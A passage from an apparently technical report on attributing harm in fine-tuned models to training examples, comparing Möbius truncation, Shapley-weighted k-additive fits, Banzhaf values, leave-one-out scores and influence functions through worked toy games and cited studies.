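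A better formula for combining the low-order coefficients would not solve the problem in general. Suppose each training example is enough to cause harm on some of the test prompts, and v(S) is the fraction of prompts on which at least one member of S causes it. Apart from its sign, the coefficient of a set is then the fraction of prompts on which every member is enough by itself. The coefficients up to order k therefore give these overlaps for all groups of up to k examples, but v(N) is the probability of the union, which those overlaps do not generally determine.

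*Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) recounts Linial and Nisan's 1990 proof that when k is below roughly √n, the overlaps can leave the probability of the union uncertain by a factor that grows as n/k². Good approximations become possible only once k is around √n or more. For 5,900 examples, √n is about 77, and with k = 2 the ratio n/k² is 1,475, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. The low-order coefficients don't contain the missing information. Methods that fit a low-order game to observed values, including those of large coalitions, avoid this particular error.

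### When truncation is safe

Truncation does little damage if the high-order coefficients are small in total. Every deleted set has at least k + 1 members, so example i's share of each is at most 1/(k + 1), and

$$\bigl|\phi_i-\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|>k}|m(S)|$$

The absolute errors of all the examples add up to at most the sum of |m(S)| over all deleted sets. The bound for a single example can be exact. In the all-needed game at k = 9, the bound and the actual error both equal 1/10. The bound can also be very loose when the signs of the deleted terms alternate. In the any-one game at k = 2, it is 167, while the actual error is 3.6.

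Small coefficients can add up to a large total because each example belongs to so many sets. In a dataset of 5,900 examples, each one belongs to 17.4 million triples. Suppose one example slightly strengthens every pair of the others, so that each of its triples has a coefficient of 10⁻⁸. No experiment could detect any one of these coefficients, but together they add 0.17 to the harm, and truncation at pairs removes 0.058 from that example's score. By comparison, the average exact Shapley value in the career-advice dataset is less than 0.0001.

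Heidari and colleagues give another sufficient condition in their paper on tractable Shapley values. They prove that if an approximate game is within ε of the true value for every coalition, its Shapley values are within 2ε of the true ones. Here the approximate game would give each coalition the sum of its coefficients up to order k. The condition can hold even when the deleted coefficients are individually large, provided they nearly cancel inside every coalition. An auditor who tests only some coalitions may find one that violates the condition, but cannot confirm that it holds for all of them.

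A softer version of the any-one game shows when deleting high-order terms stops being safe. Suppose each of ten examples causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, so that s examples cause it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors*, study this game for networks of devices that each take part with some probability. The Möbius coefficient of a set of size s is p^s for odd s and −p^s for even s, so the coefficients shrink quickly as s grows when p is small.

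| p | Exact Shapley value | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00956 | 0.01000 | 0.00955 | 0.00956 |
| 10% | 0.0651 | 0.1000 | 0.0550 | 0.0670 |
| 50% | 0.0999 | 0.500 | −0.625 | 0.875 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 | −3.5 | 8.5 |

When p is 1%, single-example terms alone give fairly accurate scores, and adding pairs makes them almost exact. At 10% and k = 3, the error is 0.0019, within the bound of 0.0024 given above. By 50%, the truncated scores are useless. The score truncated at pairs is p(1 − 9p/2), which is negative when p exceeds 2/9. With n examples, it is negative when the individual probabilities of the other n − 1 examples add up to more than 2.

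Wei and Wei prove that truncating the alternating series for the probability that no device takes part leaves an error that has the same sign as the first omitted term and is no larger in size. They use this to bound one of the integrals behind the Shapley values. When the relevant probabilities added up to 0.15, the bounds were 0.4500 and 0.45125. At a sum of 1 they widened to 0.167 and 0.260, and at 4.8 they were uninformative. An auditor can expect truncation to work in this kind of game when the examples' separate effects add up to well under 1, so that few of them overlap.

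Some research on neural networks suggests that most interactions are negligible, at least when the players are parts of an input. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports experiments in which only a few Harsanyi interactions were salient and most were close to zero. But the few that matter can still be high-order. The all-needed game has only one non-zero coefficient, the fewest a harmful game can have, and truncation deletes it.

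*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) lists the conditions under which Ren and colleagues proved that interactions are sparse. The proof assumes that there are no interactions above some order, which the paper defends on the ground that very high orders usually represent over-fitted patterns. It also assumes that the network's average output does not drop too steeply as more of the input is hidden. The analogous assumption for training data fails in the any-five game, where the harm is 1 with five examples and 0 with four. Such a threshold is quite plausible for fine-tuning, so results about inputs offer little reassurance about training data.

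### A study that truncates at pairs

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies Möbius truncation directly and shows how it can go wrong in practice. Its players are attention heads, which are components of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others, so its results cannot show how training examples interact.

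An attention head's score is its own Möbius coefficient plus half the sum of its pair coefficients, with no terms for groups of three or more heads. Bouchaffra omits those terms partly to limit computation, since a GPT-2 layer has 12 heads and therefore 4,096 subsets of heads, and partly because pairs should capture the dominant contributions where higher-order interactions are "weak or predominantly redundant".

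The value of a set of heads is the entropy of their joint output over 500 school mathematics problems, which measures how varied that output is. Bouchaffra also computed coefficients for triples and found all of them negative in three fairly small models, BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. In the first layer of GPT-2, the triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 had a coefficient of −5.403, while the pairs ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2. A typical triple's coefficient is thus about as large in magnitude as a pair's, and each head belongs to 55 triples but only 11 pairs. This undermines the claim that the higher-order terms are weak. Redundancy doesn't justify deleting them either, because it produced the most extreme scores in the ten-example games.

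The formula also has a sign error. If the value is entropy, a pair's coefficient is the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which is never positive. Bouchaffra reverses this sign for pairs, and the reported triples also follow the reversed sign, but single heads keep the original sign. The score therefore adds the overlap between heads when it should subtract it.

Deleting the higher-order terms causes large errors in BERT's first layer. Nearly all the layer's pair coefficients are 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy that 500 samples can give. Two heads can share that much information only if neither head's output ever repeats across the samples. One head then reaches the maximum by itself and the others add nothing, so the layer is an any-one game with 12 players, multiplied by 6.215. The exact Shapley value of each head is about 0.52, but truncating at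 pairs gives −28 with consistent signs and about 40 with the printed formula. The layer's negative triples also result from the sample size, since any heads whose outputs never repeat would produce them.

The pruning experiment seems more encouraging. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when Bouchaffra removed heads at random. At pruning rates of up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. This is modest evidence that the scores rank GPT-2's heads usefully, but it doesn't show that they approximate Shapley values. Comparing the two directly would have been easy for a layer of 12 heads, because it requires computing only 4,096 entropies from 500 stored outputs.

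### The other meaning of "truncation"

Data Shapley uses "truncated" to mean that a pass through the training examples stops early, not that high-order Möbius terms are deleted. Ghorbani and Zou's Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley adds the training examples one at a time in a random order and retrains after each. Once performance comes within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's performance, it stops retraining and gives the remaining examples in that order a contribution of zero. It repeats this for other random orders and averages each example's contributions.

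Stopping early saves training runs at the end of each ordering and does not delete interactions of any particular size. In the all-needed game, the harm stays at 0 until the tenth example is added, so the algorithm never stops early. It stops after the first example in the any-one game and after the fifth in the any-five game, when the remaining examples contribute nothing. With a tolerance below 1, stopping early causes no error in any of these games, and averaging over enough orderings gives 0.1 for every example.

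Ghorbani and Zou justify the shortcut by noting that adding an example usually changes performance less as the training set grows, and they set the tolerance according to the noise in the test score. The shortcut can fail if v reaches its final value early and then moves away from it. In the five-example dataset with the corrective example d, the harm is 0.4 as soon as g is added, unless a, b and c are already all present without d. The algorithm therefore often stops before measuring the effects of the other four examples. With a tolerance below 0.2, its estimates would converge to 0.02 for each of a, b and c and −0.06 for d, when the exact values are 0.05 and −0.15. These estimates are too small in magnitude but have the right signs, whereas Möbius truncation at pairs gives all four examples zero.

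## Fitting a low-order game instead of deleting terms

Möbius truncation goes wrong because it keeps the low-order coefficients of v unchanged and discards the rest. An auditor can instead use a k-additive fit, choosing new low-order coefficients so that the resulting game matches v as closely as possible on training sets of every size. With the right weights, the fitted game has exactly the same Shapley values as v, however many high-order interactions v has.

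### How the fit works

Pelegrina and colleagues published an algorithm for this in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. Applied to a fine-tuning dataset, it has five steps:

1. Choose an order k and the number of coalitions to measure.
2. Measure v(∅) and v(N).
3. Draw other coalitions at random without repeats, giving each a probability proportional to a weight w_S, and fine-tune a model on each.
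4. Find the k-additive game v_k that minimises the weighted squared error below, on condition that v_k(N) − v_k(∅) equals v(N) − v(∅).
5. Report the Shapley values of v_k as estimates of those of v.

$$\sum_{S\neq\varnothing,N} w_S\,\bigl[v(S)-v_k(S)\bigr]^2,\qquad w_S=\binom{n-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}$$

The sum runs over the measured coalitions. The condition in step 4 is the efficiency axiom, which guarantees that the scores add up to the observed harm. The weights favour very small and very large training sets, because the coalitions of size s have a combined weight proportional to 1/(s(n − s)).

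Suppose a and b together cause one unit of harm, neither does anything alone, and c is harmless. The exact Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Truncation at k = 1 would give all three examples zero. For an additive fit with scores x_a, x_b and x_c, the condition is x_a + x_b + x_c = 1, and with three examples all six weights equal 1. Five of the six coalitions have no harm, and {a, b} has one unit, so the fit minimises

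$$x_a^2+x_b^2+x_c^2+(1-x_a-x_b)^2+(x_a+x_c)^2+(x_b+x_c)^2$$

The minimum is at x_a = x_b = 1/2 and x_c = 0, which are the exact Shapley values. An additive game cannot represent the interaction between a and b, but the fit still assigns all the blame to a and b.

That result depends on having measured every coalition. If the auditor never trains on {b, c}, the last term disappears and the minimum moves to 0.25 for a, 0.625 for b and 0.125 for c, so c now gets some of the blame even though it is harmless. A fit with k = 2 recovers the correct values from the same data, provided it also keeps v_k(∅) at zero, because a 2-additive game can match this v exactly. Raising k therefore helps mainly when some coalitions are missing.

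### Why the Shapley values come out exact

Pelegrina and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that if one measures every coalition and uses the weights above, the fitted game has the same Shapley values as v for k = 1, 2 and 3. This holds for any v, even one that is far from k-additive. They conjectured that the same is true for larger k, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) have since proved it for every k up to n in *PolySHAP*. Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that the result holds for any chosen set of interactions, as long as every player keeps its own term.

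The proof treats least-squares fitting as a projection, which finds the game closest to v in some space of simple games. The Shapley values are the coefficients of the closest additive game, a result Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. Additive games form a subspace of the k-additive games, so projecting v onto the k-additive games and then onto the additive games gives the same result as projecting v directly onto the additive games. Similarly, dropping a perpendicular from a point to a floor, and then from there to a line on the floor, reaches the point on the line closest to the original point. The fitted game and v therefore have the same closest additive game, and so the same Shapley values.

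Pelegrina and colleagues write the fitted game in terms of Shapley interaction indices instead of Möbius coefficients. The index I(S) of a pair measures how much one example's effect changes when the other is present, averaged over sets of the remaining examples. Its general relation to the Möbius coefficients is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

When S is a single example i, this formula gives the Shapley value of i, so I({i}) already includes i's share of every high-order coefficient. Setting all indices above order k to zero keeps those shares, whereas setting the Möbius coefficients above order k to zero removes them. The two operations usually produce different k-additive games.

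In the game where all ten examples are needed, the index is 1/10 for each single example, 1/9 for each pair, and 1 for the full set. Keeping only the indices for single examples and pairs gives a game whose Möbius coefficients are −0.4 for each single example and 1/9 for each pair. Each example belongs to nine pairs, so its Shapley value is −0.4 + 9/18 = 0.1, which is correct. Möbius truncation at pairs gives each example a value of zero. The least-squares fit differs from setting higher-order indices to zero because it also re-estimates the indices it keeps, but its low-order coefficients can still absorb the effects of larger groups.

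### What the experiments tested

Pelegrina and colleagues tested their algorithm on games with 9 to 14 players, which were input features rather than training examples. In some games the value was the accuracy of a random forest trained on a subset of the columns in a table, such as passenger records from the Titanic. In others it was the prediction for a single image or person, or the amount of information the features share. With so few players, they could measure every coalition (512 to 16,384 per game), compute the exact Shapley values, and track the squared error of the algorithm's estimates as the number of sampled coalitions grew.

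Fits with k = 3 were usually best. Fits with k = 1 or 2 approached the exact values slowly, and k = 4 needed more coalitions to have a unique solution. KernelSHAP, an older method that fits an additive game, did better than these fits on the Titanic and breast cancer data until the number of samples was large. Pelegrina and colleagues stress that their theorem does not apply when some coalitions are unmeasured, and they know of no error guarantee for this family of estimates.

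Third-order terms do not always help. In a benchmark from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), third-order terms cut the mean squared error from 0.00034 to 0.00000032 for a property-price model with 15 features, using about 1,700 of its 32,768 coalitions. For a sentiment classifier reading 14 words or word fragments, a third-order fit was no more accurate than an additive one.

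Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP paper includes an error guarantee for the regression, taken from work by Musco and Witter. If one samples somewhat more coalitions than the surrogate has coefficients, in the right proportions, the weighted squared error is probably at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible for that surrogate. Because the exact fit is a projection, the error above that minimum equals the weighted squared distance between the sampled fit and the exact one. The bound on the error in the scores therefore grows with the part of v that the surrogate cannot represent. High-order interactions don't bias the scores when the fit includes every coalition, but they make the scores noisier when most coalitions are missing.

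In a fine-tuning audit, almost all coalition values are missing. A unique fit needs at least roughly as many training runs as the game has coefficients. For the 5,900 career-advice examples, that means about 5,900 runs at k = 1 and 17.4 million at k = 2. Pelegrina and colleagues also measure every coalition of size 1, 2, n − 2 and n − 1 before sampling at random, which takes 210 measurements for 14 features but 34.8 million for this dataset.

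Many estimators sample in pairs, measuring the complement N∖S whenever they measure S. Fumagalli and colleagues prove, in their work on the odd estimator, that with paired sampling a fit of odd order k gives the same Shapley values as one of order k + 1. An auditor who samples this way therefore gets the scores of a 2-additive fit from an additive one, without estimating any pair coefficients, and would have to raise k to 3 to change them.

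### How the choice of training sets changes the scores

The exactness result holds for one set of weights, but the best-known additive regressions on training data use different ones. *Datamodels* trains many image classifiers on random subsets of the training set, records each model's output on a test image, and fits an additive function to those outputs. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, using 17 seconds of GPU time per model. They also trained models on subsets of 10%, 20% and 75%.

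Predicted and actual average outputs had a correlation above 0.99 on new random subsets. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using these predictions, 0.4% of the data, was enough to make the model misclassify the test image. This is evidence that additive scores can identify harmful sets, though the output was a margin between logits, a scale that suits additive models.

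*DsDm* (2024) notes that such a regression converges to the true linear parameters as the number of trained models grows. Those parameters belong to the best additive fit for the chosen distribution of subsets, and are generally not Shapley values. If each example enters the training set independently with probability p, then by a theorem of Saunshi and colleagues the coefficient of example i is the average rise in v when i joins a random set drawn this way. (*Datamodels* fixes the size of the subsets instead, which makes little difference for ten examples in a large dataset.)

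This average is g(p), the curve that truncation replaces with a Taylor polynomial. It equals p⁹ when all ten examples are needed and (1 − p)⁹ when any one is enough. In the any-five game, exactly four of the other nine must be present, so g(p) equals 126p⁴(1 − p)⁵.

| Subsets used for the additive fit | Additive | All ten needed | Any one enough | Any five enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 0.387 | 0.007 |
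| p = 20% | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.134 | 0.066 |
| p = 50% | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.246 |
| p = 75% | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.000004 | 0.039 |
| Shapley weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At p = 50%, the scores are Banzhaf values, which Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf estimates. This regression doesn't force the scores to add up to the total harm. Each dataset causes one unit of harm, but the ten scores add up to 0.02 in the all-needed and any-one games and to 2.46 in the any-five game. As p approaches 0, the coefficient becomes the score truncated at k = 1, and as p approaches 1, it becomes the leave-one-out effect.

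*Datamodels* uses sparse regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. Saunshi and colleagues show that this penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. If an example is necessary for all the harm but has a score of only 0.002, that score could easily be set to zero.

The choice of subsets also affects whether the auditor observes the harm at all. Suppose the harm requires ten particular examples out of 5,900. About one in a thousand random half-size subsets contains all ten, compared with about 35% of subsets drawn in proportion to the Shapley weights. However, many of the weighted draws are extreme. One in nineteen contains a single example, and another one in nineteen contains all but one.

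No single p works for all of these games. An auditor might reasonably prefer a high p, because the model under audit was trained on the full dataset, but at 75% the interchangeable examples score almost nothing, while the examples that are all needed score well. At 10% the reverse is true. Shapley weights avoid this trade-off by averaging over every p, so they give all four datasets the same scores.

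### Coefficients of the fitted game

A fit with k = 2 also produces coefficients for pairs, which might distinguish the games. With all coalitions measured and the surrogate fixed at zero for the empty set, the Shapley-weighted fits are:

| Game | Coefficient of each example | Coefficient of each pair | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All ten needed | −0.145 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
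| Any one enough | 0.345 | −0.055 | 0.1 |
| Any five enough | 0.127 | −0.006 | 0.1 |

An example's Shapley value in a fitted game includes half the coefficient of each of its nine pairs as well as the example's own coefficient. An auditor who read only the single-example coefficients in the all-needed game would conclude that every example reduces the harm. Fumagalli and colleagues show in the PolySHAP paper that the coefficients of a fit with all interactions up to order k are exactly the order-k values of Faith-Shap, an interaction index that Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Pelegrina and colleagues' version, the single-example parameter is instead the Shapley value, so an auditor needs to know which representation their software reports.

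The pair coefficients are positive when all ten examples are needed (complete synergy) and negative when any one is enough (complete redundancy). In the any-five game, the pair coefficient is only a ninth as large. The fitted game predicts a harm of 0.47 for four examples and 0.58 for five, when the true values are 0 and 1. Its Shapley values are exact, but it does not show that the harm depends on a threshold.

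In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove related limits for explanations of individual predictions, where the players are input features. Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models has interactions, and they cannot be used to distinguish synergistic interactions from redundant ones. Order-k Faith-Shap has the corresponding limit for interactions above order k, and mixes their effects into the lower-order terms.

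Any value function v is the sum of an odd part, ½[v(S) − v(N∖S)], and an even part, ½[v(S) + v(N∖S)]. Fumagalli and colleagues show in their work on the odd estimator that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, which is why synergy and redundancy can look the same. In the all-needed game, where harm requires all ten examples, v(S) and v(N∖S) are both 0 unless S is empty or full. In the any-one game, where one example is enough, they are both 1 with the same two exceptions. The games therefore have identical odd parts and differ only in their even parts, so more precise estimates of Shapley values cannot distinguish them.

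*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) gives a practical example of a pairwise fit that looks good but misses important structure. The paper compares Shapley values with the nucleolus, another way to divide the total. A coalition's shortfall is its value minus the sum of its members' shares. The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The paper proves that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value in any 2-additive game.

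They then measured all 32,768 coalitions of 15 features in a model that forecasts retail orders. In this game, the nucleolus differed from the Shapley value by up to 0.19 of the variance in the predictions. Pairwise surrogates explained about 90% of the variation in held-out coalition values, but their estimates of the nucleolus were off by about 0.18. Surrogates with selected third-order terms came within 0.02. The nucleolus does not solve the auditor's problem, however, because it gives interchangeable players equal shares, so every example in all four ten-example games also gets 1/10 under the nucleolus.

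### How blame thins out in large groups

Exact Shapley values also become small when many examples share responsibility for harm. If t interchangeable examples together cause u units of harm, each gets u/t, however their effects combine. If more than 20 such examples together cause one unit of harm, each scores lower than an unrelated example that adds 0.05 on its own, even though the group does 20 times as much harm as that example.

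Small Shapley values are hard to estimate. Suppose 100 of the 5,900 career-advice examples are jointly necessary for all 45 percentage points of misalignment, so each has a Shapley value of 0.45 points. If the auditor adds examples in random orders, the whole 45-point jump goes to whichever member of the group comes last, so after 50 orders at least half the group has received no credit. Results also vary between training runs. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,400 orders, or about 8 million fine-tuning runs, to reduce the standard error to half of a member's Shapley value. An auditor who already knew the group could estimate its combined value much more easily, because the errors in its members' scores would largely cancel.

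Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, analyse the redundant case. They divide the training set into clusters and assume that each cluster contributes a fixed utility u_k as long as at least one of its n_k examples is present. Each cluster is therefore an any-one game, and each member's Shapley value is u_k/n_k. The Banzhaf value, u_k/2^(n_k − 1), falls much faster as the cluster grows, because a random half of the data almost always contains another member of a large cluster.

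An auditor measures harm instead of utility. Suppose 100 near-copies of one bad example cause 40 points of misalignment, and a single unrelated example causes 1 point. Each copy scores 0.4 and the unrelated example scores 1, so an auditor who removes the highest-scoring examples first starts with the smaller problem. The 40 points then remain until the last copy is removed.

The choice of test prompts can remove even the differences in Shapley value between clusters. If each cluster affects only its own prompts, and the prompts are spread over the clusters in the same proportions as the training examples, u_k is proportional to n_k. Every training example then has the same Shapley value, so the ranking is arbitrary. An audit that draws its prompts from the same mix of topics as the fine-tuning data could come close to this situation.

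Brajovic and colleagues also found signs of the problem in real data. They removed CIFAR-10 images from the lowest Banzhaf value to the highest, aiming to keep accuracy high. This worked better than random removal until about half the dataset was gone. After that, values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random removal, while noisier values from 1,000 models still did slightly better.

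## Finding out which interactions an attribution method keeps

Few audits use a Möbius truncation or a Shapley-weighted fit, because both need more fine-tuning runs than most auditors can carry out. Auditors usually turn instead to methods that score every example from a single training run or a finished model. These methods can be classified by the highest order of interaction they keep and the dataset they expand around.

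A method has order 1 if it always scores a group of examples as the sum of its members' scores, and order 2 if it also adds a term for each pair. The expansion point depends on which models the method uses. Möbius truncation uses models fine-tuned on a few examples, so it expands from the empty set. A method that uses the gradients of the finished model expands from the full dataset.

The expansion point matters only when the method drops some of v's interactions. In the polynomial form of v, x_i is 1 if example i is present. Replacing each x_i with 1 − y_i, where y_i is 1 if the auditor deletes example i, doesn't change the polynomial's degree. A k-additive game therefore has order k whether one counts additions or deletions, and an order-k expansion is exact whether it starts from the empty set or the full training set. If v has interactions above order k, the two expansions can give completely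 different scores.

### Leave-one-out scores

The value v(N) is the sum of all the Möbius coefficients, and v(N∖{i}) is the sum of those for sets without i. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{S\ni i}m(S)$$

The leave-one-out effect includes interactions of every order, but it gives each member of S all of m(S), whereas the Shapley value gives each member m(S)/|S|. Truncation at k = 1 keeps only m({i}).

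When all ten examples are needed, the only non-zero coefficient is 1 for the full set, so each example's leave-one-out effect is 1. When any one is enough, the coefficients of the sets that contain example i alternate in sign as set size increases, and they add up to (1 − 1)⁹ = 0. When any five are enough, the sum over set sizes five to ten is 126 − 630 + 1,260 − 1,260 + 630 − 126, which is also 0.

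To see what higher orders would add, let w(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R) be the harm that disappears when the auditor deletes the group R. For the all-needed game, w is an any-one game, because deleting any one example removes all the harm, and for the any-one game, w is an all-needed game, because the auditor has to delete all ten examples to remove the harm. The any-five game becomes an any-six game, because removing the harm takes six deletions.

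| Game | Harm from training on one example | Leave-one-out effect | Lowest non-zero order from the empty set | Lowest non-zero order from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten needed | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Any one enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Any five enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Leave-one-out scores thus find a group that causes harm only when all ten of its examples are present, while Möbius truncation misses it at every order below ten. If any five of the ten are enough to cause harm, low-order terms miss the group whether they are measured from the empty training set or the full one. The career-advice dataset may resemble this second case.

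Adding pair terms at the full dataset can make individual scores worse. The games w and v have the same Shapley values, because deleting examples in one order is the same as adding them in the reverse order. Truncating w at pairs in the all-needed game therefore gives each example a score of −3.5, the same as truncating v at pairs in the any-one game.

### Influence functions

Leave-one-out scores still require one fine-tuning run per example. Influence functions estimate them from the finished model, and Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation for groups. Let ℓ_j(θ) be the training loss on example j when the model has parameters θ, and suppose that training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss. Now give the examples in a group R some extra weight ε:

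$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j\in N}\ell_j(\theta)+\epsilon\sum_{i\in R}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Setting ε = 0 gives the model under audit. Setting ε = −1/n cancels the group's losses, which is the same as deleting the group and retraining. At each minimum the gradient of the objective is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\sum_{i\in R}g_i=0$$

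Here g_i is the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, and H is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. If H is invertible, a step of −1/n moves the parameters by approximately the sum of u_i/n over the group, where u_i = H⁻¹g_i. The last step is to treat the harm f(θ) as a linear function of the parameters near θ̂:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\;\approx\;-\frac1n\sum_{i\in R}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}u_i$$

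The right side is a sum with one term per example, so the method has order 1 and expands from the full dataset. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the approximation and doesn't show what retraining would do.

The formula also requires a smooth f. A misalignment rate based on a grader's verdicts has no useful gradient, so the auditor must instead use something like the log-probability of a harmful answer. This changes the scale, which also changes the interactions.

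Influence scores need not sum to the total harm, v(N) − v(∅). At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients g_i sum to zero, so the scores of all n examples also sum to zero, whatever v(N) is. Taken literally, the formula implies that deleting the entire dataset would change nothing. Fine-tuning usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the sum won't be exactly zero, but it still need not equal v(N) − v(∅).

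The group prediction can be far off even in a model with one parameter. Suppose ten of 100 training examples have the value 1 and the other ninety have the value 0, and training sets θ to their mean, 0.1. Let the log-odds of a harmful answer be 100(θ − 0.05). The full dataset gives log-odds of 5, or a 99.3% probability of harm, and deleting the ten gives log-odds of −5, or 0.7%. For the squared-error loss (θ − x_i)²/2, where x_i is the value of example i, H is 1 and g_i is θ − x_i. The influence formula then attributes 0.6 percentage points of the probability of harm to each of the ten examples. These attributions add up to 6.0 points, but deleting all ten examples lowers the probability by 98.7 points.

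### Why additive group scores often rank well

Early tests on real data were more encouraging. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared the summed influence of the examples in a group with the actual effect of deleting the group. The two correlated surprisingly well across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, even where the absolute and relative errors were large.

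The one-parameter model has the same pattern. Deleting more of the ten examples always removes more harm, and the influence formula always predicts a larger reduction, so it ranks these groups perfectly even though it understates the effect of deleting all ten by a factor of about 16. The ranking fails once the comparison includes a different kind of group, because an unrelated example that adds 8 points of harm on other prompts would rank above all ten together.

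Based on their theoretical analysis, Koh and colleagues also warn that the strong correlation arises only in certain settings. To study the errors, they compared influence with a one-step Newton approximation, which they found surprisingly accurate. This approximation takes a single step of Newton's method on the loss of the remaining data, so it uses the curvature after the deletion, while the influence formula uses the curvature before it.

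In one of their case studies, on a task about chemicals and diseases, each group was the set of examples labelled by one automatic rule. A rule's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled but not with its average accuracy. An audit that scores documents or data sources may similarly give large sources high scores mainly because they are large.

### Second-order influence

The influence formula contains two linear approximations, and researchers have tried to improve each. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, expand the parameter change to second order in ε. Heo and colleagues instead keep the linear parameter change and expand the target f to second order:

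$$v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\;\approx\;-\frac1n\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}u_R-\frac1{2n^2}\,u_R^{\top}H_f\,u_R$$

Here u_R is the sum of u_i over the group, and H_f is the Hessian of f. The last term sums κ(i, j) = u_iᵀH_f u_j over pairs, including each example paired with itself, so the deletion game w has order 2. If κ is positive for two different examples, deleting both lowers f by less than the sum of their separate effects.

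Heo and colleagues mostly take f to be a loss on held-out data. If that loss curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive for two examples that shift the parameters in similar ways. For a classifier with two classes and a single linear layer (logistic regression), they prove that

$$\kappa(i,j)=s_{ij}\,(p_i-y_i)\,(p_j-y_j)$$

where s_ij measures the similarity of the two inputs, p_i is the predicted probability for example i, and y_i is its label (0 or 1). Since the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the two factors in brackets have the same sign when the labels agree. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, and similar examples with different labels complement each other by sharpening the boundary between the classes.

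An auditor's f may curve the other way. In the one-parameter model, the probability of harm, q, is near its ceiling, where the sigmoid curves downwards, so κ is negative for any two of the ten examples. If f is instead the loss on a safe answer, −log(1 − q), it curves upwards and κ is positive for the same pairs. The next table gives the predicted and actual fall in f when the auditor deletes all ten examples.

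| Target f | Additive influence | With second-order parameter change | With pairwise target term | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful answer | 6.0 points | 6.6 points | 32.5 points | 98.7 points |
| Log-odds of a harmful answer | 9.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Loss on a safe answer | 8.9 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

Correcting the parameter change removes nearly all the error in the log-odds, which are linear in θ, but barely reduces the error in the probability, which comes mostly from the sigmoid's curvature. Adding the pairwise target term improves the probability prediction, but it still misses two-thirds of the effect. With a hard threshold, as in the any-five game, f would be flat around the full dataset, so the pairwise term would be zero.

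The method of Basu and co-authors has order 2 in this setup, because differentiating the zero-gradient condition again gives a product of two sums over the group, one of Hessians and one of parameter shifts. Heo and colleagues nevertheless describe it as lacking a comparable pairwise structure. Their more practical objection is that a second-order expansion in ε is unreliable for neural networks, where the minimum need not move smoothly as ε changes. Basu and co-authors also reported worse results on non-linear models.

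### Retraining tests of the pairwise term

Heo and colleagues tested these estimates on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST digits, small networks on FashionMNIST, Concrete and Parkinsons, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination they built 50 groups, each containing a random training example and the 399 examples with the most similar model outputs (99 for Concrete). They deleted each group, retrained from scratch, and measured the change in average test loss.

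The rank correlation between additive influence and the measured effects ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, with gains of up to 0.67. Adding Basu et al.'s correction gave unstable results, and combining it with the pairwise term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Two other additive methods, TRAK and TracIn, did about as well as additive influence.

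This is good evidence that pair terms matter for groups of similar examples, which Heo and colleagues chose because additive scores handle them badly. But 400 examples are less than 1% of the MNIST training set, so the tests stay close to the full dataset, where a second-order expansion is most accurate. The tests don't show that the method could find a group whose effect appears only after a large deletion.

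In a second experiment, Heo and colleagues used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on 13,534 random examples and computed gradients at that checkpoint. They then picked another 13,534 examples one at a time from a pool of about 270,000, penalising candidates similar to those already chosen, and fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples. They repeated this for seven target tasks.

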